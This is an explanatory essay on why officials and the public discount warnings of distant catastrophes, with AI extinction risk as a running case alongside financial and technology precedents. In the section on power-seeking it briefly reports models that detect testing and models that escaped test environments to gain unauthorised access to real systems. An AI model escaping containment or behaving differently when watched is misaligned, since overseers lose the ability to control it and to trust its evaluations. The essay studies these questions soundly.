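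The first statement is weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere employee could write the same thing. The second is more persuasive because it embarrasses his employer. But even the second is ambiguous when a company is preparing to go public, as Fortune says Anthropic was, because the missing plan might alarm investors or lead them to conclude that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

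An official can assess a warning without settling what the companies' motives are. Meyer and his colleagues distinguish a claim about harm from a claim about what to do, and a company's interests probably distort the second more than the first. An official can take the danger seriously, check whether scientists with no stake in the company agree, and still reject the rules the company prefers.

### Choosing between experts

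Scientists with no stake in the companies disagree too. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They used language models to break each argument into premises and to pair optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other. They then looked for the root of each dispute, meaning a disagreement that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. They compared the types of root with the types of premise the speakers used.

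| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure to control it could be final. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the study covers only what they said in public. Still, it suggests that asking both sides for more facts about current systems won't help an official much. It would be more useful to ask each side what it expects to see in the next two years if it is right.

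Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy offer a way to judge the warner instead. Their book *Warnings* (2017) looks at experts whose correct predictions others ignored, whom they call Cassandras. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article by Clarke, they include Ivor van Heerden, who concluded from models of storm surges that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a hurricane like Katrina, and a Boston accountant who saw that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse. From such cases Clarke and Eddy built a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", with four headings:

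- the warner
- the decision-makers
- the nature of the issue
- the critics

Clarke told Big Think that the warner matters most. MIT News reports that he said at a public event that the warner should be a recognised expert in the field who has studied the problem and relies on data. In his cases, the warner was also an outlier whom other experts disagreed with. Officials applying his other criteria look for reasons people might reject a sound warning, such as ideology, an existing agenda, the size of the problem or the feeling that nothing like it has ever happened.

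The checklist is a reasonable guard against dismissing someone too quickly, but it is poor evidence that the person is right. Most of it explains why people ignore warnings, and they would ignore a mistaken prediction of an unprecedented disaster for the same reasons. The checklist also has the selection problem, because it was based on predictions that came true. If 80 percent of people who gave correct warnings were data-driven outliers, but so were 60 percent of those who gave mistaken ones, finding those traits would raise a 5 percent chance of being right only to about 6.6 percent.

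A review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) notes that at least one person in it did persuade the authorities, who then protected a nuclear site properly. The reviewer found little difference between this person and those who were ignored, except more confidence or perhaps a louder voice. If so, officials may be responding to a trait that has little to do with accuracy.

### The case against extinction probabilities

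Listeners who cannot tell whether to trust the person warning them may ask for a probability instead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give such estimates no weight. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

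One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. This does not work for extinction through AI because no past event resembles it closely enough. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species do not show whether anyone will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can use physics to estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

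Estimates of the risk from AI rest on personal judgement, and experts disagree widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and a quarter of them gave 12 percent or more. Among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, the median was 0.38 percent, and a quarter gave a number close to zero.

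A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimate to trust, because errors about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that telling this forecaster from a perfect one would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, and about 100 million with another common scoring rule. They also see reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and in some circles a high estimate has become a sign of commitment.

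They object partly on democratic grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's hunch is not one. They worry especially about multiplying a guessed probability by an almost infinite loss, since that could justify nearly any restriction. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

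They are right that nobody should treat 3 percent as a measurement, but their argument gives no reason to think the true figure is low. They set aside reasons the estimate might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They also say that limits on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that this is itself a confident forecast on a subject where they consider forecasts unreliable.

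How much the unreliability of risk estimates matters depends on how burdensome the proposed measure is. If a precaution were justified at any risk above 0.1 percent, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster would both support it, even though their estimates differ eightfold. If it were justified only above 1 percent, they would disagree about whether to adopt it. Rough estimates can therefore support less burdensome precautions, such as safety testing, much more easily than a ban on powerful systems.

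### Whether political concern has outrun the argument

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the reasoning behind the warnings rather than the numbers. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the common argument that advanced AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that a system will pursue it however much it harms others, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

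Defenders of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. Researchers rewarded one system for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that modern language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

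Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved, roughly, that if one shuffles the values an agent places on different outcomes, under most arrangements the agent does better by keeping its options open than by being shut down. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about a system that people have trained to have particular values. Most ways of shuffling his own values would make him a criminal, he argues, but luck is not the reason he isn't one.

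Governments have taken the danger from AI seriously. Thorstad mentions the international summit British prime minister Rishi Sunak held in 2023 and the AI safety bill California's legislature passed in 2024. He argues that such unprecedented concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and that those who warn about AI have not yet supplied one.

His criticism works best against people who present disaster as the expected result of building advanced AI. It is weaker against those who say only that the chance is too high to ignore, because a danger may be large even if an argument fails to prove it. A chatbot's statements in conversation are also weak evidence of how it will behave. Coxon told Mills that current models can detect when someone is testing them. Fortune reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments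 and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents are very far from seizing power over humanity, but they show that a model may understand instructions and still not stay within limits.

### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Both criticisms give officials a reason to wait for better evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the best reason for early precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience of them. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, because for most dangers a society can start cautiously, watch what goes wrong and correct its rules.

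Suppose a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a $10 billion precaution would fully prevent the disaster. If clear evidence will always arrive in time, the government should wait, because it will have to pay only if the threat is real, for an expected cost of $1 billion. But suppose that half of all real threats strike before the evidence appears. Waiting then carries a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 5 percent chance of having to pay the $10 billion later. Acting at once has a lower expected cost if the disaster would cost more than $190 billion.

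The decision therefore depends heavily on whether warning signs appear before a danger does irreversible harm. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about this. If LeCun is right that progress is gradual and failures are recoverable, officials can safely demand firm evidence. If Yampolskiy is right, the first conclusive evidence could be the catastrophe itself. Incidents like those of summer 2026 lend some support to both views. The models escaped, as pessimists fear, but the companies found out and paused some of their tests.

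The reply that proof would come too late has limits, since anyone can say the same of an imaginary danger. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments don't prepare for an alien invasion on those grounds. Wiener also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so officials need to examine the remedy as carefully as the threat. For instance, if only careful companies paused AI research, the least careful one could end up in the lead.

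## How listeners discount harm that is distant or without precedent

Someone who trusts an expert and accepts her evidence may still give a distant danger too little weight. Psychologists have proposed several reasons. There is good evidence that people respond weakly to large numbers and are less likely to act on a danger when those around them are calm. Researchers still dispute whether people are generally too optimistic, and whether a danger worries them less because it feels far away.

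### Optimism about one's own future

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect a better future than the evidence supports. In the study that started this research, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought themselves more likely than others to have the good experiences and less likely to have the bad ones. They could not all be right, because a group's members cannot be safer, on average, than the group as a whole.

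Other researchers have found the same pattern. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful 2020 repeat of a later Weinstein study, though the effect was weaker than in the original (d = −0.40). The statistic d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions*, by Magnus Bergquist and colleagues, pooled 83 results from 70,337 people in 17 countries and found a similar gap. In 81 of the results, people rated their own risk below other people's (d = −0.54). According to the University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others*, the two exceptions were groups of farmers in China and South Korea who had already felt the effects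 of climate change.

The pattern does not prove that anyone is biased, however. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, point out that people who knew their own futures perfectly could produce it too. About 6 percent of people in the UK develop lung cancer. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), those 6 percent would circle +3, the highest number available. The other 94 percent would know they were safe and might modestly circle −1. The average answer would be

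0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

Researchers would read this as optimism, even though nobody made a mistake. The same statistical effect should make people look pessimistic about rare good events, whereas real optimists would be hopeful about those too. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, by Kruger and Burrus, found apparent pessimism about rare good events and common bad ones. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism.

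The climate results have a related weakness, because the studies did not measure anyone's actual risk. The gap was larger in low-risk regions such as Europe. It was also larger when people compared themselves with their compatriots or with all humanity. A European is probably right to think that climate change threatens her less than it threatens the average human.

Some psychologists study optimism by testing whether good news changes people's beliefs more than bad news. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports a small difference of this kind among 604 people (d = 0.16). The difference explained only about 1 percent more of the variation in their environmental behaviour four weeks later. Critics suspect that the test itself creates the difference, since a 2022 study found it even for neutral events. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failure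 to reproduce that finding.

People may be too optimistic about their own risks compared with other people's, but this explains little about how they judge extinction, which would spare nobody. They also don't seem to think extinction is especially unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China for the chance that it would happen within about a century. The median answers were 5 percent and 15 percent respectively, compared with the 6 percent that 80 specialists gave in another survey. Such answers may depend heavily on the wording of the question. When an earlier study asked when extinction would come, only 3.1 percent of participants said within 100 years.

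### Judging likelihood by remembered examples

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. For *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the famous people had more names on the list.

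A better-known example from the same paper has less support. People tend to think that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, and Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that words are easier to recall by their first letter. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested that explanation and found that ease of recall did not predict people's judgments about letters. The heuristic is real, but it does not explain every mistake that psychologists have attributed to it.

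People cannot recall examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener argues that people who rely on the availability heuristic will therefore neglect such dangers. This is plausible, but it extrapolates far from experiments with lists of names. But films and novels can make an event easy to picture even if it has never happened, which may partly explain why people give extinction such high odds.

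### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far away an event feels in time, place, likelihood or social closeness. According to construal level theory, the main theory about it, people think about distant events more abstractly. Liberman and Trope (1998), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*, asked students to describe ordinary activities, such as reading a science fiction book, that they would do either tomorrow or next year. Students who imagined the later date wrote more about why they would do the activity and less about how.

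Construal level theory does not clearly imply that people care less about distant harm, since someone who thinks in terms of reasons and principles might be more willing to protect future generations. The evidence on climate change is also mixed. In a thesis on the subject, Elias Keller notes that recent reviews have pointed out inconsistent results and questioned whether the theory is the right approach. Advocates should therefore not assume that making a danger feel closer will make people act on it.

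Listeners may also discount future harm deliberately. Governments commonly give costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a loss of $100 billion in 50 years counts the same as a loss of $8.7 billion today. An advocate who objects has to challenge the discount rate, because the official has not misperceived the harm.

### Very large numbers of deaths

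William Desvousges and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Later surveys have often found that people offer more for larger quantities, but the offers usually grow much more slowly than the quantities. Economists disagree about how far poor survey design explains the cases where offers don't rise.

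Coleman and colleagues found something similar for human deaths. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely a danger to everyone on earth would have to be before governments should make it their highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent. Half of the participants had first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and their median for the whole world was only 9.5 percent. Participants apparently hadn't taken in how many more people the world has, about 8,000 times as many, until they had the city to compare it with. Even 9.5 percent is a high threshold, because a 1 percent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

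### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who work on them think extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because it would also rule out all future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit held this view and expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Someone who says the second difference is greater considers extinction uniquely bad. Other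 participants read altered versions of the outcomes.

| Version | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| People die (no prompt) | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

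The percentages show the share of participants who considered extinction uniquely bad. In the plain version, most did not. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and forget about the long run. More people considered extinction uniquely bad in the zebra version, which drew attention away from human victims. The sterility version had a clear effect only in the UK. Among people who called existential risk their most important cause, 24 of 28 considered extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

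A warner and an official can therefore agree on the chance of extinction and still disagree about how bad it would be. The official need not be wrong. Half of the British participants who read the reminder still did not consider extinction uniquely bad, and a person who cares mainly about people now alive has no reason to. The last version also includes a promise of a near-perfect future, which no warner can honestly guarantee.

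But the result does little to explain government inaction, because someone who thinks extinction is only slightly worse than the death of 80 percent of humanity still has a strong reason to prevent extinction. In another of the studies, Americans rated the need to prevent it at 6 out of 7.

### The smoke-filled room

People can also take a danger less seriously when those around them ignore it. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

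Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each person had been as likely to report the smoke as someone sitting alone, at least one member should have reported it in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody did in only three of the eight. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people alone noticed the smoke after about 5 seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20.

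The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people misread one another's private opinions. Each person hides her unease to avoid looking foolish, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Participants who stayed in the room tended to say they had decided the smoke was not from a fire.

The eight groups were a tiny sample, but later research supports the general effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined studies of more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others moderately reduced helping, though less so in dangerous emergencies. A crowd can still help more often even if each member holds back. If ten bystanders each have only a 20 percent chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 89 percent of the time. This could reconcile the effect with a study of video recordings of real public conflicts, described on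 the podcast Skeptoid, in which somebody stepped in about 90 percent of the time, most often when many bystanders were present. A fight is also easier to recognise than a fire behind a vent. Warnings about distant risks are ambiguous, as the smoke was, so the original experiment is probably the closer comparison.

Telling people what others really think may do little to change their own views or behavior. Geiger, Koehler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, studied 3,653 adults in 11 countries. Most people believe that humans are causing climate change, but they can underestimate how many others agree. Learning the true figure had almost no effect on participants, apart from a possible slight increase in their willingness to speak up.

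### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest advocates of research on controlling advanced AI, used the smoke experiment to argue that governments and scientists should not wait for a clear signal. He pointed out that most fire alarms do not mean there is a fire, and that smoke under a door is stronger evidence. He argued that people leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that leaving will not look silly, and that people who hesitate when they see smoke think they are unsure whether there is a fire but are really afraid of embarrassment.

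Yudkowsky predicted that every sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, would remain open to dispute until somebody had built it. He noted that even inventors often fail to see their own success coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

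He also doubted that researchers who called AGI distant had any real model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. In a survey, 352 researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 44 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the estimate was 121 years.

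Wright and Fermi are selected examples, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that other people who said "fifty years" were right. He argued that a breakthrough two years away feels much the same to a researcher as one fifty years away. If so, an expert's impression that AGI is distant should not reassure an official much.

Grace (2021) agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but denied that they need an alarm to overcome it. Even real fire alarms often fail to get people to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed even though an alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to leave.

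Grace argued that society usually comes to accept a danger gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. In the 1970s a few biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Their concern spread despite opposition from colleagues and led to a conference at Asilomar in California on how to do the work safely. Concern about the ozone layer was already growing when the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the evidence in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Grace found no single moment in either case when everyone agreed it was time to act. The bombing of Hiroshima came closest to such a moment for nuclear weapons, but it did not make clear what people should do next.

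Both arguments have partly held up for AI. Concern spread through open letters and reached an international summit in 2023 without any decisive event, as Grace would expect. But the signs are still disputed, as Yudkowsky predicted, and Congress's reaction to Coxon's resignation was mixed. Grace's examples also do not show that gradual acceptance is fast enough. Two of them, climate change and Covid, caused serious harm while people were still arguing.

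She also argued that a fire alarm works partly because someone decided long beforehand what people should do when it rings. Nobody looks frightened for having written the rule or for following it. Officials could do the same for AI by agreeing in advance which test result would trigger which precaution.

### Whether politicians reason differently

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. Politicians might reason better, since they make risky decisions for a living. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer et al., 2018) tested this by giving the same decision tasks to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel.

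The politicians did no better than citizens, and on some tasks they did worse. They were more likely to continue a failing project because they had already spent money on it. They were also more likely to choose a policy when the researchers described it as the existing one. Their willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the same outcomes were presented as gains or losses, and they weighed present against future rewards differently from citizens. The preference for existing policy is the most troubling result for advocates, who nearly always ask for a change.

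More evidence may not overcome such habits. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public services. The politicians misread figures that contradicted their political views, and they relied on those views more when given more evidence. Caviola and colleagues found that American local officials feared blame for warning about an unlikely loss, so their study also gives no sign that holding office removes ordinary worries.

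No politician in these experiments answered questions about extinction or AI. The results are a good reason not to assume that a minister will correct the public's mistakes, but they do not show how she would respond to a warning from a trusted adviser.

### Persuaded listeners who do nothing

A larger limit of the psychological account is that people can fully accept a warning and still not act on it. When Coleman and colleagues surveyed Americans, 63 percent of one group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments. Another group ranked it sixth on average among eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, even though this group also thought that extinction would be very bad and that governments could meaningfully reduce the risk.

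Correcting people's reasoning did not change their priorities. The exercise with the city of one million halved the median threshold at which participants said extinction should come first. Yet on a scale from −3 (favour current issues) to 3 (favour preventing extinction), participants who did the exercise scored 0.64 and those who didn't scored 0.54, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its cost. Most could do it correctly afterwards, but their priorities were almost identical to those of untrained participants (−0.69 and −0.68). The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 percent compared with 12 percent for the untrained group.

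Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed. People may feel a stronger duty to relieve present suffering, or doubt that anyone knows which precautions would work. Better information about the danger would not address either concern.

Officials who already know the danger face further obstacles. Nathan and Hyams (*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, 2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Many considered existing safeguards against global catastrophe inadequate, and several thought it would take a disaster to improve them. Nathan and Hyams also cite research showing that even well-intentioned senior decision-makers who accepted the threat of climate change struggled to change much while keeping their jobs.

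## What economic booms and political confidence do to warnings

Officials find it harder to act on a distant risk when the economy is growing and the risky activity gets some of the credit. A boom can weaken a warning in four ways:

- People take recent success as evidence of safety.
- More people profit from the activity and would lose money if it slowed.
- The warner looks like an enemy of progress.
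- Leaders who have claimed credit for the boom would have to criticise their own record.

A warning that faces these pressures may still be wrong, and officials are right to count the real benefits of a boom. But the pressures can defeat good warnings as easily as bad ones, as three American cases between 1998 and 2005 suggest.

### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. In the 1990s banks traded more and more derivatives "over the counter", meaning privately instead of on an exchange. Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small US agency, thought the government might not be watching this market closely enough. In early 1998, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official, phoned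 her. He reportedly said that 13 bankers in his office expected the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she even asked for public comments.

Born raised the subject with other regulators that April. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes handwritten notes of the meeting, which may not give anyone's exact words. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified", and Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, feared the business would move to London.

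On May 7 Born went ahead. CFTC (1998) announced a "concept release", which contained no new rule, only questions to help the agency decide whether to change its approach. The same day Rubin, Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission expressed "grave concerns", and they soon asked Congress to stop the CFTC from regulating these contracts. Born (1998) objected in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* that the Treasury's bill would keep her agency from acting in the market.

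The Treasury had a serious legal argument. Hawke, one of its under secretaries, told a House committee that Born's questions implied that many swaps, a common type of derivative, were legally futures contracts. Some swaps depended on securities prices, and the law banned most futures of that kind without letting the CFTC make exceptions, so existing contracts might be unenforceable. Hawke also described how derivatives helped ordinary businesses, such as a small exporter worried about exchange rates. He accepted that derivatives might make a market crash worse, and wanted regulators to study the question without frightening the market.

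Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, was unconvinced by the Treasury's argument. She wrote in an email that, by its logic, no regulator could ever discuss regulating a market. She also recalled Greenspan's own remark that nobody had tested these contracts in a falling market.

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily and used derivatives, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion rescue by private firms. A month later Congress barred the CFTC from acting for six months. While officials were drafting a report on the fund, Douglas Elmendorf of the Council of Economic Advisers recommended emphasising that innovation had made the old rules inadequate. He wasn't sure how true this was, but wrote that "it absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

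Born left the government in June 1999. In 2000 Congress exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from oversight. The face value of these contracts, which is much larger than the money at risk, grew from $95 trillion at the end of that year to $673 trillion in June 2008. When the insurer AIG needed a government bailout during the financial crisis, it had $79 billion of exposure to mortgage-linked derivatives. The official inquiry into the crisis called the 2000 law a "key turning point", though Born was one of its members. Rubin told the inquiry that he had not opposed regulation but that the industry's resistance was too strong to overcome. Bill Clinton said in 2010 that he had been wrong to take his advisers' advice.

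The boom was probably not the only reason Born lost. She thought some officials wanted to keep the banks happy, but others opposed regulation on principle. In Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, she describes Greenspan as "absolutist" on the subject, so he would probably have resisted her in a recession too.

### Raghuram Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to discuss Greenspan's long tenure, which was about to end. Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told them that new financial products had made society better off but might also have raised the small chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*).

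He worried mainly about how fund managers were paid. Investors rush into a fund that beats its rivals but are slow to leave one that lags, so a manager gains more from success than he loses from failure. The easiest way to look skilful is to take a hidden tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. A manager can do this by guaranteeing other people's debts for a fee.

Suppose a strategy beats its rivals by 2 percentage points in 19 years out of 20 and falls behind them by 60 points in the other year. On average it costs investors 1.1 points a year:

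(19 × 2 − 60) / 20 = −1.1

A manager who takes a risk with a 5 percent chance of going bad each year still has a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of ten good years in a row, with a bonus for each. If other managers take the same risk, he is even safer, because when they all fail together he looks no worse than anyone else.

Rajan expected people to reply that the system had been stable for years. He warned that a long calm is weak evidence about rare disasters, and that surviving a fall in share prices did not mean the system would survive a credit shock.

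Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied to Rajan in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005) that output and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years. He also cited 2001–03, when lenders kept lending even though share prices fell and more borrowers defaulted. That episode was much stronger evidence of resilience than the twenty calm years. If a fragile system has a 2 percent chance of a crisis each year, it has a 67 percent chance of getting through twenty years without one. Someone who first thought the system equally likely to be fragile or perfectly safe should, after twenty calm years, still think there is a 40 percent chance that it is fragile.

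The two men also disagreed about the remedy. Rajan suggested requiring managers to invest perhaps 10 percent of their pay in the funds they ran and to leave it there until a year after they quit. Kohn thought employers and experienced clients would insist on sensible pay anyway. He recalled that a 1993 law meant to discourage some kinds of executive pay had encouraged stock options, which people later blamed for corporate scandals.

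Kohn's remarks also show how closely the argument was tied to Greenspan's record. He began with what he called the "Greenspan doctrine" and ended by rejecting changes to monetary policy partly because they would break with Greenspan's tradition. According to The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026), others were less polite, and Summers reportedly called Rajan's warnings misguided or Luddite. Rajan had congratulated policymakers for encouraging financial change, but this did not protect him from the charge of opposing progress.

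### Bill Joy and the technologies of the dot-com boom

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was also an insider, but a much more drastic critic than Rajan. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds materials and machines from individual atoms and molecules. He feared that the products of these technologies could copy themselves and spread out of control, and that small groups would need only knowledge to misuse them. Governments had controlled nuclear weapons, but companies were developing these technologies in a competitive market, and Joy saw "no profit in publicizing the dangers". He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

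Joy's essay appeared just as the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index reached its peak. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff (2000) that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightened them. Joy had tried to prevent this response by describing his career at length and insisting that he was no Luddite. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accused him of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years. Brown and Duguid, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, compared the debate with the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse.

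The US government had just committed itself to one of the technologies. In January 2000 Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and proposed raising federal spending on the field from $270 million to $495 million. Congress approved $422 million. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, an account by two of its White House advocates, describes very little opposition apart from Joy's article.

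Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late*, suspect that this commitment affected how scientists judged the danger. If machines could copy themselves uncontrollably, giving up some research would make sense. Most scientists found that unthinkable, so they had to conclude that such machines were impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that this is speculation.

Joy did get a hearing. Jackson (2000), in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*, reports that he spoke at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation that May, in a talk co-sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency. The nanotechnology programme also paid for research on the technology's effects on society, as its founders had planned to do before his essay appeared. But over four years this research received about $10 million out of $2.7 billion, or less than 0.4 percent.

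The dot-com crash offers a rough test of how much the boom had hurt Joy's warning. If the boom had been the main obstacle, officials should have listened more once share prices fell. Instead, nanotechnology funding reached $961 million in 2004, and Bennett and Sarewitz found that scientific criticism had kept his scenario out of most mainstream discussion. The critics may have been right about nanotechnology. Joy thought the breakthrough behind self-copying machines was likely within 20 years, but it did not come. His view that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 looks much more plausible now than it did then.

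### Whether hard times are worse

Research on climate change suggests that recessions do not make people more cautious, and may even make them less concerned. If prosperity made people careless, we might expect a recession to have the opposite effect.

Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, compared unemployment in US states with Google searches and national surveys. When a state's unemployment rose, its residents searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". They also became less likely to think global warming was happening or to support policies against it. Scruggs and Benegal (2012) reached a similar conclusion from European data and more than thirty years of American polls. American concern fell sharply after 2008, and they argued that party politics, media coverage and the weather could not explain the timing. They expected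 concern to rise again once employment recovered.

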